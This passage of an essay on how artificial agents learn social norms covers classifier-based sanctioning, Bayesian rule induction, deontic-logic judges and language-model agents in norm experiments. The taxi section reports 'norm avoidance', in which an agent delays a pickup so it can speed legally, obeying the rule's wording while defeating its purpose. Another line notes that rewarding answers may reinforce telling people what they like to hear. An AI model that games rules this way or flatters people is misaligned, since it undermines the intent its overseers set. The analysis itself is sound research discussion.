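where the letters stand for the number of places given to each colour. By this formula, a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. The agents have to agree on a colour, though, and half of them get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 points for a green one. They also have to share the planting, which earns nothing in itself.

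The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the agents clean up much more of one kind than of the other, and cleaning both equally is no better than cleaning neither. Again the agents need to pick a common task and then get enough of the group to do it.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. In the berry game, when agents had the classifier, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average. These agents also got more total reward than agents without the classifier, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped and excluding the bonus for punishing. In the cleaning game, the groups settled on one kind of pollution and their total reward also rose.

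The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the groups didn't achieve this by fighting less. Agents without a classifier also use the beam, since a hit freezes a rival for 25 steps and leaves more food for the shooter. Agents with the classifier aimed more selectively at those that were idle or planting the wrong colour, which made it easier for the agents they hit to learn what to do instead.

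Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If the agents in a group happened to plant a lot of blue early on and to zap idlers, their classifiers learned to approve of planting blue, and the agents then punished anyone who did something else. Agreeing on blue was worse than agreeing on red, but much better than not agreeing at all. By a rough calculation from the game's rules, if all the agents eat equally, a red field is worth an average of 1.5 points per berry and a blue one only 1 point, so a group that settles on blue loses a third of what it could have had. But an evenly mixed field grows only a third as many berries as a blue one, and its harvest is worth about half as much.

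The classifier made the agents agree on a norm but didn't help them choose a good one, because it learned to predict what the group punishes, whether or not the punishment does any good. The researchers consider this a strength for modelling human societies, where many norms are arbitrary or harmful. In the berry game, most groups had settled by 100 million steps and changed little afterwards, though one later returned to complete idleness.

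### Which parts of the model did the work

To find out what the result depended on, the researchers changed one part of the design at a time and ran the cleaning game ten times for each change.

| Change to the design | Effect on the group's total return |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning throughout | A large early rise, then a quick decline |
| Each agent learns only from sanctions it saw itself | Better than without a classifier, but worse than with the public record |
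| Bonus and penalty both set to 0.9, instead of 1 and 2 | Slightly lower than in the full design, but still better than without a classifier |

A public record of sanctions therefore helps but is not essential. The third change is harder to interpret because it altered both the penalty's size and its ratio to the bonus. At 0.9, the penalty is also smaller than the 1 point an apple is worth, so an agent can profit by zapping an innocent neighbour to get its apple.

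The need to freeze the classifier is a problem for the view that agents need a model. Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible explanations for it without settling on one. The classifier may forget the norm, since a group that has stopped a behaviour produces no more examples of anyone punishing it. Or the agents may stop idling so quickly that stray zaps start to hit cooperators, and the classifier learns to label them as punishable. A model was attractive mainly because it could follow a norm as the norm changed, which a frozen classifier can't do. If the group later found that idleness did no harm, every agent would still earn a bonus for zapping idlers.

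The classifier also judges only other agents. An agent learns to plant the group's colour by being zapped when it doesn't, just as agents in the berry taboo experiment learned to avoid pink. The experiment is therefore good evidence that *enforcers* need a shared model of what counts as an offence when no designer has supplied one, but much weaker evidence that an agent needs a model to comply. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test whether a newcomer without a classifier would learn to fit in just as well.

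### Inferring rules from what others do

An agent could instead consult its model when deciding how to act, and the model could consist of rules rather than a network's response to an image. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, designed agents of this kind. The agents plan their actions with a model of how the world works. They learn which rules are in force, but don't learn their behaviour by trial and error.

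The researchers extend the Markov game in two ways. They define a norm ν as a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has broken the norm. They also give each agent an initial belief about which norms everybody follows. The agents assume that one set of norms applies to all of them, and that the others mostly comply while otherwise pursuing their own interests. In a simplified form that treats the norms as independent, an agent's reward becomes

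$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

where *P* is the agent's confidence that the norm is in force, *C* is how much it dislikes breaking it, and *h* is its history. Suppose that an agent is 70% sure that a neighbour's apples are off limits, and that breaking this rule costs it 1 point. Taking an apple worth 1 point is then worth only 0.3. The agents in the experiments used shortcuts instead of the full sum. Some complied with every rule they were at least 95% sure of, and others repeatedly drew a set of rules at random, according to their beliefs, and followed it for a few steps.

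Their world has an orchard, a river that gets dirty and a patch of land for each agent. An agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Some norms are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's land. Others are obligations with a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds more than 30% of the river polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

A learner works out the norms by looking for behaviour that self-interest doesn't explain. Suppose a farmer walks past a ripe apple on a neighbour's land. An agent that cared only about apples would probably have taken it, so the farmer's restraint is evidence of a rule. The learner uses its own planning to calculate how likely the farmer's action would be with and without the rule, and updates its belief that the rule exists using Bayes' theorem.

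The numbers in the following example are only illustrative. A learner starts with a belief of 0.1 that the rule exists. It expects to see compliance with probability 0.9 if the rule exists and 0.5 if it doesn't, so each time it sees someone comply, the odds in favour of the rule go up by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After five such observations, the odds are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 1.8^5 \approx 2.1$$

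which corresponds to a probability of about 0.68. On the way there, the belief rises to 0.17, 0.26, 0.39 and 0.54. Nine observations in a row would take it past 0.95. A single breach after the fifth would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.5 and bring the belief down to about 0.30. If people were equally likely to comply with or without the rule, the factor would be 1 and the learner would learn nothing, however long it watched.

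### Speed, newcomers and forgotten duties

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put one learner among three experienced agents that followed five norms. The learner considered 68 candidate rules and gave each an initial probability of 0.05. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, while reinforcement learners without a model of the world had needed millions of steps in earlier work. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reinforcement learners, because the rule learner could see the whole state of the world and started with a planner and a list of possible rules, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' agents also had to learn to see and move from pixels.

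The learner also adopted many rules that nobody was following. By the end, it had adopted an average of 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the rules it had adopted were real, or about four out of roughly thirteen. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, because the learner evaluated each rule separately and a river that is more than 40% dirty is also more than 30% dirty. Others were based on coincidence. For example, the learner adopted a rule against moving when the river was more than 55% dirty because it had never seen anyone do so, but the others cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty.

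The learner made the opposite mistake with a real norm that required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them, and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. People usually recognise when someone is trying and failing to do their duty, but this learner had no way to tell whether a duty was hard to fulfil or didn't exist.

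Another experiment tested whether norms could outlast the agents that started them. Six agents had limited lifespans, and each one that died was replaced by a newcomer that knew none of the norms. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when the agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. The prohibition applied to everyone, so a newcomer could learn it from five others. Each obligation applied only to agents in a particular role, and only two agents had each role at a time, so a new cleaner had just one older cleaner to watch. The researchers suspect that a shortcut in their method also contributed. The agents redrew their set of rules every ten steps, and an agent partway through a duty would drop it if the rule didn't come up again, which would have left newcomers with even less evidence that the duty existed.

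Shared norms can also arise where none existed. Three agents that began with little belief in any rule tried some out, took each other's experiments as evidence, and converged on a common set without any sanctions. Many of these norms were pointless, including one of the most frequent, a rule against moving while facing east. As with the blue berries, agents that believed in a norm produced the evidence for it, and nothing in the process checked whether the norm was useful.

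Such norms stay stable because the designers built in a dislike of breaking them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a set of norms is guaranteed to be stable if agents believe in it strongly enough and dislike breaking it enough. They defend leaving out sanctions by arguing that sanctions give both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply, and that designers can often supply the reason directly. This is a fair division of the problem, but it means that their experiments are evidence only that agents need a model to learn what the norms are. The experiments don't show how an agent that starts out caring only about apples would come to care about norms.

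### Norms that arrive already written in logic

Designers can also give the learner its norms in formal terms instead of having it infer them. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) compares the learner to Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and adds a judge of its actions, modeled on Jiminy Cricket. The norms are written in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. For example, one norm for a self-driving taxi is **F**(stop | on_road), which forbids stopping when the taxi is on the road.

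After each action, the judge turns the state of the world into a list of facts and checks them against the norms. Norms have exceptions, and several parties may disagree about them, so the judge contains a model of each party's arguments. Suppose the taxi stops on the road to pick up a customer. The taxi company's model contains the argument that taxis are exempt, and the law enforcement model contains the counterargument that the exemption lapses when there is a parking space nearby. If there is a space nearby, the prohibition applies, and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1 alongside its ordinary reward.

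The taxi keeps two running estimates for every action, one of future reward and one of future violations. It chooses the most rewarding action from those with the fewest expected violations. Alcaraz illustrates this with a customer waiting by a road with a 50 km/h speed limit.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
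| Drive to the parking space at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the parking space at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. Alcaraz keeps the two estimates separate because, if violations only reduced the reward, a large enough reward could outweigh any violation.

In tests on a small grid of streets, the taxi learned to earn 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a norm. In another version, it lost nothing by delaying a pickup, and the speed limit didn't apply to a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening, because that taxi counted as late. The taxi learned to wait until evening to collect its passenger so that it could speed legally. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The taxi had an accurate estimate of violations, used it in every choice, and never broke a rule. By the definition of representation as tracking and use, it represented the speed limit as written, but nothing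 in it tracked the purpose of the speed limit or its exception.

The taxi needs the judge only during training. Afterwards, it drives using its two estimates, and an operator can switch a norm on or off if the taxi trained with that switch. Adding a new norm requires retraining. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's planning agents are more flexible because they can act on a rule as soon as they believe it exists, provided it is on their list.

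### Who supplies the vocabulary

That list is the weakest point in the case for rule inference. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated their 68 candidate rules by combining a few kinds of fact, including whether a spot holds an apple, whose land it is on, how dirty the river is, which way an agent is facing and how long ago it last paid someone. A rule that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplying them, so no amount of evidence can raise it. Suppose the group's real norm is to clean unless you are ill, and the list has no term for illness. When the learner sees ill cleaners stay at home, it becomes less confident that anyone has to clean.

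The list of possible rules grows very quickly as terms are added. There are 175 ways to choose one, two or three conditions for a rule from 10 yes-or-no facts, and 166,750 ways from 100 facts. The learner adopted about two false rules for every real one when it had only 68 to choose from, and a longer list contains more accidental patterns that it could mistake for norms.

Honesty would need different terms, because a rule against deceiving buyers refers to what the buyer believes. The agents in these experiments could see everything in their world only because it didn't include anyone's beliefs. Alcaraz's system uses rules about what counts as what, so that leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing. A designer would have to add by hand that calling a bruised apple sound counts as deceiving, along with every other way of misleading someone. The thesis also includes a method for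 learning the exceptions to a norm from data. That method has to start from a known norm, though the norm can come from existing techniques for extracting norms from observations.

The Classifier Norm Model needs no such list. It can learn a norm that no designer thought of or has a word for, as long as breaches look different from compliance in a single image. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and suggest giving the classifier short video clips. A video would show a seller handing over an apple and speaking, but it would not show what each party knew, and whether the seller was lying depends on that. Shard theory's modest point applies to both the classifier and the rule learner, since neither can respond to a difference that its inputs or its vocabulary leave out.

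A defender of this view can reply that people already have concepts to draw on when they infer norms. A child who works out that it mustn't take a neighbour's apples already understands "neighbour" and "take". The agent might still need a model of the norm, even if the concepts in that model have to come from elsewhere. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a large language model could propose which rules are likely, or judge whether behaviour complies with a rule written in ordinary words. The agent would then get its concepts from what people have written.

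## The case that language supplies the concept

Most people learn what honesty is from others who already have words for lying, bluffing and tact, and who argue about which is which, rather than from their own rewards and punishments. On the third view, abstract norms are products of a culture, stored in its language, and an agent acquires them by learning that language, so we should not expect it to find them by trial and error from scratch.

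A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of human text. That text includes many examples of people deceiving each other and of others commenting on it, so the model is exposed to the concept of deception long before anyone gives it a task. It also has the vocabulary that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's rule learner lacked, so it can at least represent a rule such as "clean unless you are ill".

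*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the change with a cleaning robot that safety researchers described in 2016. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, which probably belongs to someone. In 2016, researchers assumed that a designer would have to write a reward function for the robot. Rewarding a clean floor is easy, but nobody knew how to write down all the common-sense exceptions. A robot that runs on a language model already has the common sense that people want their phones back, so its owner can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. When such systems fail, the paper argues, they resemble actors who have forgotten which part they are playing more than machines that ignore side effects.

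### Acting by completing a pattern

The theory of appropriateness is the most developed version of this view. Leibo and colleagues (2026) present it as a theory of human behaviour in which each person has something like a language model in the brain. People act by predictive pattern completion, predicting what someone like them would do next and then doing it. The theory describes how people organise information on the way to a decision, and doesn't claim that they literally talk to themselves as they do so.

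A decision begins with an observation *o*, written as text. The agent then builds up a working text, adding one piece at a time. Some pieces come from memory, where the agent looks for whatever best matches the situation. Others are the network's answers to questions:

$$z^{(k)} \sim p\left(\,\cdot \mid \phi_k\big(o, z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(k-1)}\big)\right)$$

Here *p* is the network, φ*ₖ* turns the working text so far into the next question, and *z*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the answer, which the agent samples from the network's probabilities. The last answer is the action.

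In the paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably take the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden works the same way, but probably more strongly, and it comes up whenever apples are around. If she sees a plate instead of the banana, she needs no memory that plates are inedible, because the network already contains that knowledge.

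An agent's behaviour depends heavily on the questions it asks itself. To behave appropriately, it asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and finally "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" An agent that instead lists its options, works out their consequences and picks the one with the highest expected value behaves like the rational actor of economics. Leibo and colleagues consider this way of deciding a learned practice like any other, which a community of economists expects of its members. Even a goal is only part of the working text, so if that text contains an instruction to maximise quarterly profits, the network continues it with the kind of thing that businesses do.

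They also cite a study of bow makers among the Hadza, hunters in Tanzania who get most of their meat with bows. The makers are experts, but they were systematically unaware of some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most explained their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". This fits people reproducing a cultural pattern better than people working out each design from its consequences.

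### Sanctions as information

The zaps in the poisonous-berry experiment took points from their targets, but in the theory of appropriateness, a sanction has no built-in penalty. Information from other people counts as a sanction if it changes the network's predictions so that the less likely of two actions becomes the more likely one.

Suppose a market trader has, say, a 0.4 probability of mentioning that an apple is bruised. She then hears that the other traders have stopped greeting a man who hid a bruise, and the probability rises to 0.8. The gossip has acted as a sanction on her, although it was about somebody else and she has lost nothing. Leibo and colleagues give the example of telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

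They argue that standard reinforcement learning has trouble explaining how people learn from sanctions on others. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did learn from such sanctions, but only with a separate classifier and a bonus for agreeing with it. A language model agent can learn from a single remark if it already understands the remark as disapproval. That understanding is cultural, because a gesture that insults people in one country may mean nothing in another.

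Choosing one action over another is normative when, by convention, strangers approve of the first or disapprove of the second. The weight of precedent makes something a convention, and the theory proposes a test for this. An experimenter replaces a fraction *f* of the agent's memories of people doing one thing in a given situation with memories of people doing something else. If the agent follows convention, it should become steadily more likely to do the second thing as *f* grows. The experimenter can't do this to a person but can easily edit the memory of a language model agent.

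The test depends on deciding which memories are of the same act. According to the theory, two descriptions mean nearly the same thing in a context if swapping one for the other barely changes what the network predicts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid c)\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid c')\,\big] < \varepsilon$$

Here *c* is the original context, *c′* is the context after the swap, ε is a small threshold, and *D*ₖₗ measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. Replacing "she hid the bruise" with "she turned the bruised side down" would probably pass. Replacing it with "she wound back the odometer" would probably fail, because one leads to predictions about fruit and the other to predictions about cars. An abstract norm has to cover both, but the formula only handles rewording, so the network has to learn the connection between the fruit and car cases from its training on text. The case for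 language assumes that it does, and the definitions don't show this.

### From a sign on the wall to a habit

A single norm can illustrate the theory's account of learning. Suppose a new trader reads a sign at the market that tells traders to point out bruises. She now holds an explicit norm in memory. When a customer picks up an apple with a bruise on the underside, she remembers the sign. She is selling to a stranger, she is a trader at this market, and traders here point out bruises, so she mentions the bruise. On a busy morning, she might say nothing because she doesn't think of the sign.

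After she has done this hundreds of times, the rule moves from her memory into the network. Leibo and colleagues call this consolidation and compare it to further training of a language model on new text, and to the sleeping brain's replay of the day's events. The norm is now implicit, so she mentions bruises without thinking of the sign and would continue if someone took it down. According to the theory, the brain holds the new rule in the hippocampus, which quickly stores particular episodes, and the habit in the neocortex, which slowly learns regularities.

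This explains why distraction affects the two kinds of norm differently. An explicit norm needs room in the working text, so a competing task can push it out, while an implicit norm needs only a short completion. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under mental load kept their moral judgments but stopped producing justifications for them. They also think implicit norms usually override explicit ones when the two conflict. Someone who feels obliged to give to the distant poor can argue the feeling away by noting that richer people don't give. Arguments, good or bad, have much less effect on an implicit norm, which changes through repetition. They see the same difference in language models, where changing the weights produces a desired behaviour more reliably than asking for it in a prompt.

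The theory deliberately leaves open how the network should learn from its experience, and the choice of method could matter a lot. The trader's sales fit the rule "point out bruises", but they also fit the wider norm "do not mislead buyers". If consolidation stores only the rule about bruises, she may not mention a worm. This is Sellars's problem again, because a finite history fits many rules. Her earlier knowledge of language may make her more likely to learn the wider norm, since people who talk about bruised fruit also talk about cheating, but this needs testing.

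Consolidating a rule into the weights also makes it harder to tell whether the agent represents the norm. While the rule is a sentence in memory, an experimenter can delete it and see whether behaviour changes. After consolidation, the agent could have an internal state that tracks whether a buyer is being misled, or just a habit triggered by brown spots on the goods.

### Why they no longer start from reward

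Joel Leibo and Raphael Köster, who helped develop the theory, also helped build the poisonous-berry world, and Leibo worked on the early Cleanup and Harvest experiments. In their 2026 paper, they list such work among the theories they oppose. One of their objections is that modellers have to choose the rewards with little real-world evidence to guide them, even though small changes in those rewards can change the result. In the berry world, for example, agents gained from punishing offenders only because the designers had set the reward for doing so higher than the penalty for firing.

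They also argue that a fixed reward function can't easily explain why someone who loved rock music comes to prefer electronic music. In their theory, preferences are completions, which change with a person's memories and company. They start from an agent that already has a culture, which lets them set aside how an infant acquires one. They accept that the theory therefore explains less about where culture came from.

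Supporters argue mainly that this theory is simpler. Reward theories assume that people maximise something and also need a reward function for each situation, whereas this theory needs only pattern completion. But a reward function can be a handful of numbers, while a language model contains billions, all fitted to what people have written. Modellers don't have to choose these numbers by hand, which is a real advantage, but the numbers still come from outside the theory. Modellers also still decide which questions the agent asks itself, and the experiments that supporters cite show how much depends on that choice.

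### Punishment and gossip in simulated groups

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tried to reproduce two human experiments using agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents received a text description of each game and answered a set of questions before acting. The researchers started with few questions and added more only when the agents failed to behave like people. Logan Cross is also an author of the 2026 theory paper.

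In the first experiment, an agent watches a player with $10 share none of it. The agent can pay $2 to take $6 from that player, with no immediate benefit to itself. A new player, the chooser, then decides how much money to entrust to the agent. The experimenter triples that amount, and the agent decides how much to return.

With only the basic questions, every agent punished. Giving each agent its own background and personality produced variation closer to that among people, but choosers still trusted punishers no more than anyone else. They trusted punishers more only after the researchers added a question about what kind of person their partner was. The table shows the average shares of money that players sent and returned with both additions.

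| | People | Language model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to those who had punished | 61.9% | 50.0% |
| Sent to those who had not | 45.5% | 41.0% |
| Returned by those who had punished | 45.3% | 55.0% |
| Returned by those who had not | 36.9% | 45.0% |

Both effects run in the same direction as in the human data, though punishing earned the agents less extra trust than it earned people. Cross and colleagues then added a condition, absent from the original study, in which choosers did not learn who had punished. Across 400 runs, the share of agents that punished fell from 64.8% in public to 48.9% in private. Cross and colleagues attribute the drop to concern for reputation, and the punishment that remained to an intrinsic motive to uphold fairness. For the agents, "intrinsic" can only mean that text about people like them continues with punishment even when nobody is watching. Even so, these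 agents punished without a bounty, which the berry agents needed in order to learn to punish at all.

The second experiment was a public goods game. Each of four players received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the game doubled and divided equally among them. A player got back only half of each point they contributed, so they always ended up with more by keeping it. In some conditions, players could send gossip about a partner to that person's next group. In others, they could also vote to exclude someone for a round.

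The agents from the first experiment reproduced only three of the six effects found in people. They contributed more when gossip was possible, but when it wasn't, their contributions didn't decline over time as human contributions do. Adding a question about the best strategy for maximising long-term earnings removed most of the mismatches. Contributions then fell in the basic game and were highest with both gossip and exclusion. The one remaining mismatch was in the gossip-only condition, where human contributions declined and the agents' stayed flat. Adding a question about the agents' emotions didn't improve the match.

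The agents had to think about their earnings to resemble people, which is awkward for a theory meant to do without reward. Leibo and colleagues could reply that calculating one's earnings is a practice that people learn and apply where appropriate. But then the theory should predict when an agent will start calculating, and in this case the researchers decided when.

GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiments, which were published in 2014 and 2016. Its behaviour is therefore better evidence that a model can learn how people enforce norms from language than that the agents learned a norm from each other's behaviour.

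### Agreeing on a letter

A second line of evidence concerns whether language model agents can settle on a new convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent sees its last five interactions, but nobody tells it that it belongs to a group.

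With three of the four language models, the group agreed on a letter by the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. In a simpler version with two letters, an agent that had just matched its partner repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had just failed to match switched 97.3% of the time.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference. Agents using Llama 3.1 initially split evenly between Q and M, but a bias appeared once they had a history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Small asymmetries like this pushed the groups towards M, and testing each agent alone before it had any history would not have revealed them.

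The researchers also added agents that always used the losing letter, to find out how many it took to overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, it was about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its outcome. They also argued that the classic game makes agreement almost automatic, because agents drop all other names after a match. The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepted that leakage is an important concern but maintained that language models can show genuinely emergent group behaviour.

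Although Ashery and colleagues' agents could choose any letter on the list at any time, they repeated a successful choice 99.4% of the time, almost as if they had dropped the other letters, so their agreement is not very surprising. Leakage from the training data is a less damaging objection, at least to the view that norms come from language. If a model has read that groups settle on a common name and acts accordingly, it is doing what that view says people do. Reading about the game would also hardly tell a model which letter its group would choose, since this varied from run to run.

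The experiment's bigger limitation is that a shared letter is only a convention, not a norm, because no agent faced disapproval or any other sanction for choosing Q. The agents also had a reason to agree, because the instructions stated the payoffs and told them to maximise their points.

### Whether human values are mostly words

Some supporters extend the view from norms to human values in general. The brain's basic rewards, for things like food and warmth, are strong when a need is unmet but give little guidance to someone who is fed and safe. To decide what to do, that person falls back on what people in their position are supposed to do. They have learned this largely by prediction, from a culture that constantly talks about right and wrong. As a result, concepts such as justice and loyalty are prominent in their model of the world, and reward easily attaches to them.

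On this account, praise for a fair act makes fairness itself attractive, and some of the attraction spreads to whatever the person associates with fairness. This could explain why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to correlate, and why reading can change someone's values. Learning from reward is also easier on this account than it was in the berry world, because learning to predict has already produced a detector for unfairness and reward only has to select it.

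Reinforcement learning might pick out the wrong concept, though. When people reward an agent for honest answers, they could be reinforcing either honesty or saying what they like to hear, since human text contains both ideas.

Critics reply that there is no reason to privilege words over other concepts. Many words have two meanings, and people easily value one and not the other. Many people also struggle to say what they value, and some have little inner speech. Supporters answer that by "linguistic" they mean abstract concepts that language has helped to shape. This is reasonable, but it gives up part of the claim. If the concept is what matters and the word is only a label, an agent might get the concept in some other way, and language would just be the richest source.

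Another objection is that basic rewards don't fade once people have eaten. The drive for status, for example, is as basic as hunger and remains active in comfortable people. Supporters accept this but point out that local values determine what brings status.

The view may also seem wrong on reflection. The values people put into words are partly the ones that spread well, and someone who thinks hard about what they care about may find that their stated values rest on something older. For example, a person may feel compassion first and only later adopt a theory about whom to help. An agent that learned from text would learn both the theory and the excuses people have written for ignoring it.

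### A culture that already has the norm

An agent can learn honesty from language only if the people who wrote the texts already had the concept. This view doesn't explain how people first acquired it. Reward and punishment might, in which case the first view would describe how norms begin and this one how newcomers learn them. But a language model gets its concepts by predicting text, before any training by reward, so it can't be used to test whether reward alone can produce an abstract norm.

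The texts also contain bad norms. Leibo and colleagues point out that a model trained only on writing from 1950 would absorb that period's assumptions about women and authority. Any large body of writing about honesty also describes liars, so a network that can continue the story of an honest trader can also continue the story of a crooked one. Which story it continues depends on its answer to the question "What kind of person am I?" Language can supply the concept of honesty, but the agent's memories, instructions or further training must make it honest.

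Even an agent with the right identity could talk itself out of following a norm. Leibo and colleagues describe how political partisans who are good at maths can use that skill to explain away figures they dislike. Similarly, a trader with a large vocabulary can decide that the mark on the apple is a blemish and that the sign only mentions bruises. Games with shared resources can test whether language model agents act on norms they can state.

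Two conjectures of the theory are that groups with established norms will tend to keep them, and that newcomers will adopt those norms by watching whom the group sanctions. Leibo and colleagues cite Cross and colleagues for the conjecture about newcomers, but all the players in that study's public goods game started together, so nobody joined a group whose norms were already in place. The evidence on stability from the naming game is mixed. Conventions that formed by themselves lasted, but when the researchers started all the agents in a Llama 3.1 group on the letter the models favoured less, the models' preference outweighed the precedent and the group switched to the other letter without outside pressure.

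A better test of adoption would use a norm too odd to appear in any text, such as a rule that traders must not sell to two people in a row from the same side of the stall. An experimenter could establish the rule in a group and then add two kinds of newcomer. Both would see the same sales, but only one kind would see the group disapprove when someone broke the rule, and neither would hear the rule stated. If only the first kind adopted the rule, sanctions would have worked as information. The experimenter could then train these newcomers on their experiences, erase their memories and see whether the norm remained. Teo has proposed a similar test, using a new game that models can't have read about. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), neither that design nor the dispute over the naming game had yet been tested.

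## How an agent can tell from its surroundings what is approved

Whichever of the three views is right, a newcomer has to observe evidence of what its group approves of. A language model may already have the concept of a fair share, but it can't have learned from its training text that this particular group expects each member to clean the river every third day. In most experiments the designers put this evidence in the agent's observations, and the more they put in, the less the agent had to work out for itself.

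### What others do

Other agents' behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, because a newcomer can observe it without anyone having to break a rule. If everybody leaves the last apple on each tree, there may be a rule about last apples. But a habit can be common without anyone caring about it. For example, the last apple might usually hang too high to reach. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's rule learner adopted some of its false rules because of coincidences like this.

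An agent may learn more by watching what others punish. In her talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield (2025) criticises models of norms based only on whether agents comply. In her view, punishment keeps a norm going, so a newcomer should try to predict what will be punished.

### Sanctions received and sanctions seen

An agent that is punished learns that somebody wanted to hurt or stop it, but not why. In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, a zap freezes its target, and a second zap within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps. An agent zapped beside a ripe berry can't tell whether the agent that zapped it objected to its idleness or wanted the berry, because the zap has the same effect either way.

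The agent can still learn from how often different behaviour gets zapped. Raw counts mislead here. If 80% of the agents that get zapped are grey, but 80% of all agents are grey, then being grey carries no extra risk. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to work out the probability of a zap for each colour:

$$P(\text{zapped} \mid \text{grey}) = \frac{P(\text{grey} \mid \text{zapped})\,P(\text{zapped})}{P(\text{grey})}$$

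They then measured how strongly the group's zaps teach an agent to switch from one behaviour to the other by taking the difference between the logarithms of two such probabilities. Suppose the group zaps grey agents in 4% of encounters and red ones in 3%. The difference is log(4/3), or about 0.3. If the rates change to 6% and 1%, the difference rises to about 1.8, even though a group with equal numbers of each colour fires the same number of zaps as before.

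Zaps fired to win a berry probably distort this signal by falling more often on idlers, who spend their time among the berries and so get in their rivals' way more. An idler's risk of being zapped could therefore be higher before any agent zaps others for idling. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the classifier first picks up a pattern as simple as "zap an agent if it might compete with you over a visible berry". The classifier then rewards agents for repeating that pattern, so a norm against idling might start out as a way of getting food.

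Sanctions on other agents carry the same ambiguity but give an agent far more data than its own punishments do. With sixteen agents and a public record, 100 steps of play can produce up to 1,600 opportunities to punish. Outside the laboratory, though, such records are rare. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues, 2024) points out that sanctions may not be public, which can leave too few examples to train a classifier. A bystander may also miss part of the event. For example, a driver who hears a honk in heavy traffic knows that somebody objected but often can't tell to whom.

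Silence is even harder to interpret. Vinitsky and colleagues count it as approval whenever an agent could fire at another but doesn't, which is reasonable when the agent would lose little by firing. But a train passenger who says nothing to a smoker may disapprove strongly and just want to avoid a quarrel.

### Grey agents and free riders

A visible mark helps because it links a sanction to something the target did earlier. In both of Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an agent's colour shows its latest work and grey agents are mostly idle, so an enforcer can identify a likely free rider it has never seen before.

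Grey is only a rough guide to who has been idle. In Allelopathic Harvest, a coloured agent that eats a berry turns grey with probability

$$P(\text{turns grey}) = 1 - m$$

where *m* is the share of the field planted with the most common colour. In an evenly mixed field, *m* is a third, so an agent that has just planted will turn grey after its next berry two times out of three. It then looks idle although it has done some work. In a field that is 90% red, the probability is only 0.1. An agent that planted once and has done nothing but eat since then is still more likely to be coloured than grey after six berries, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. So the mark makes workers look idle early in training, and later it hides idlers. The cleaning game uses a different rule, under which an agent turns grey only when it eats a 21st apple without cleaning.

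The researchers tied the probability to *m* because agents had few berries left to replant once almost the whole field was one colour. Agents that had done their share could then turn grey and look like free riders. Without the adjustment, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid this, even though the work was unnecessary.

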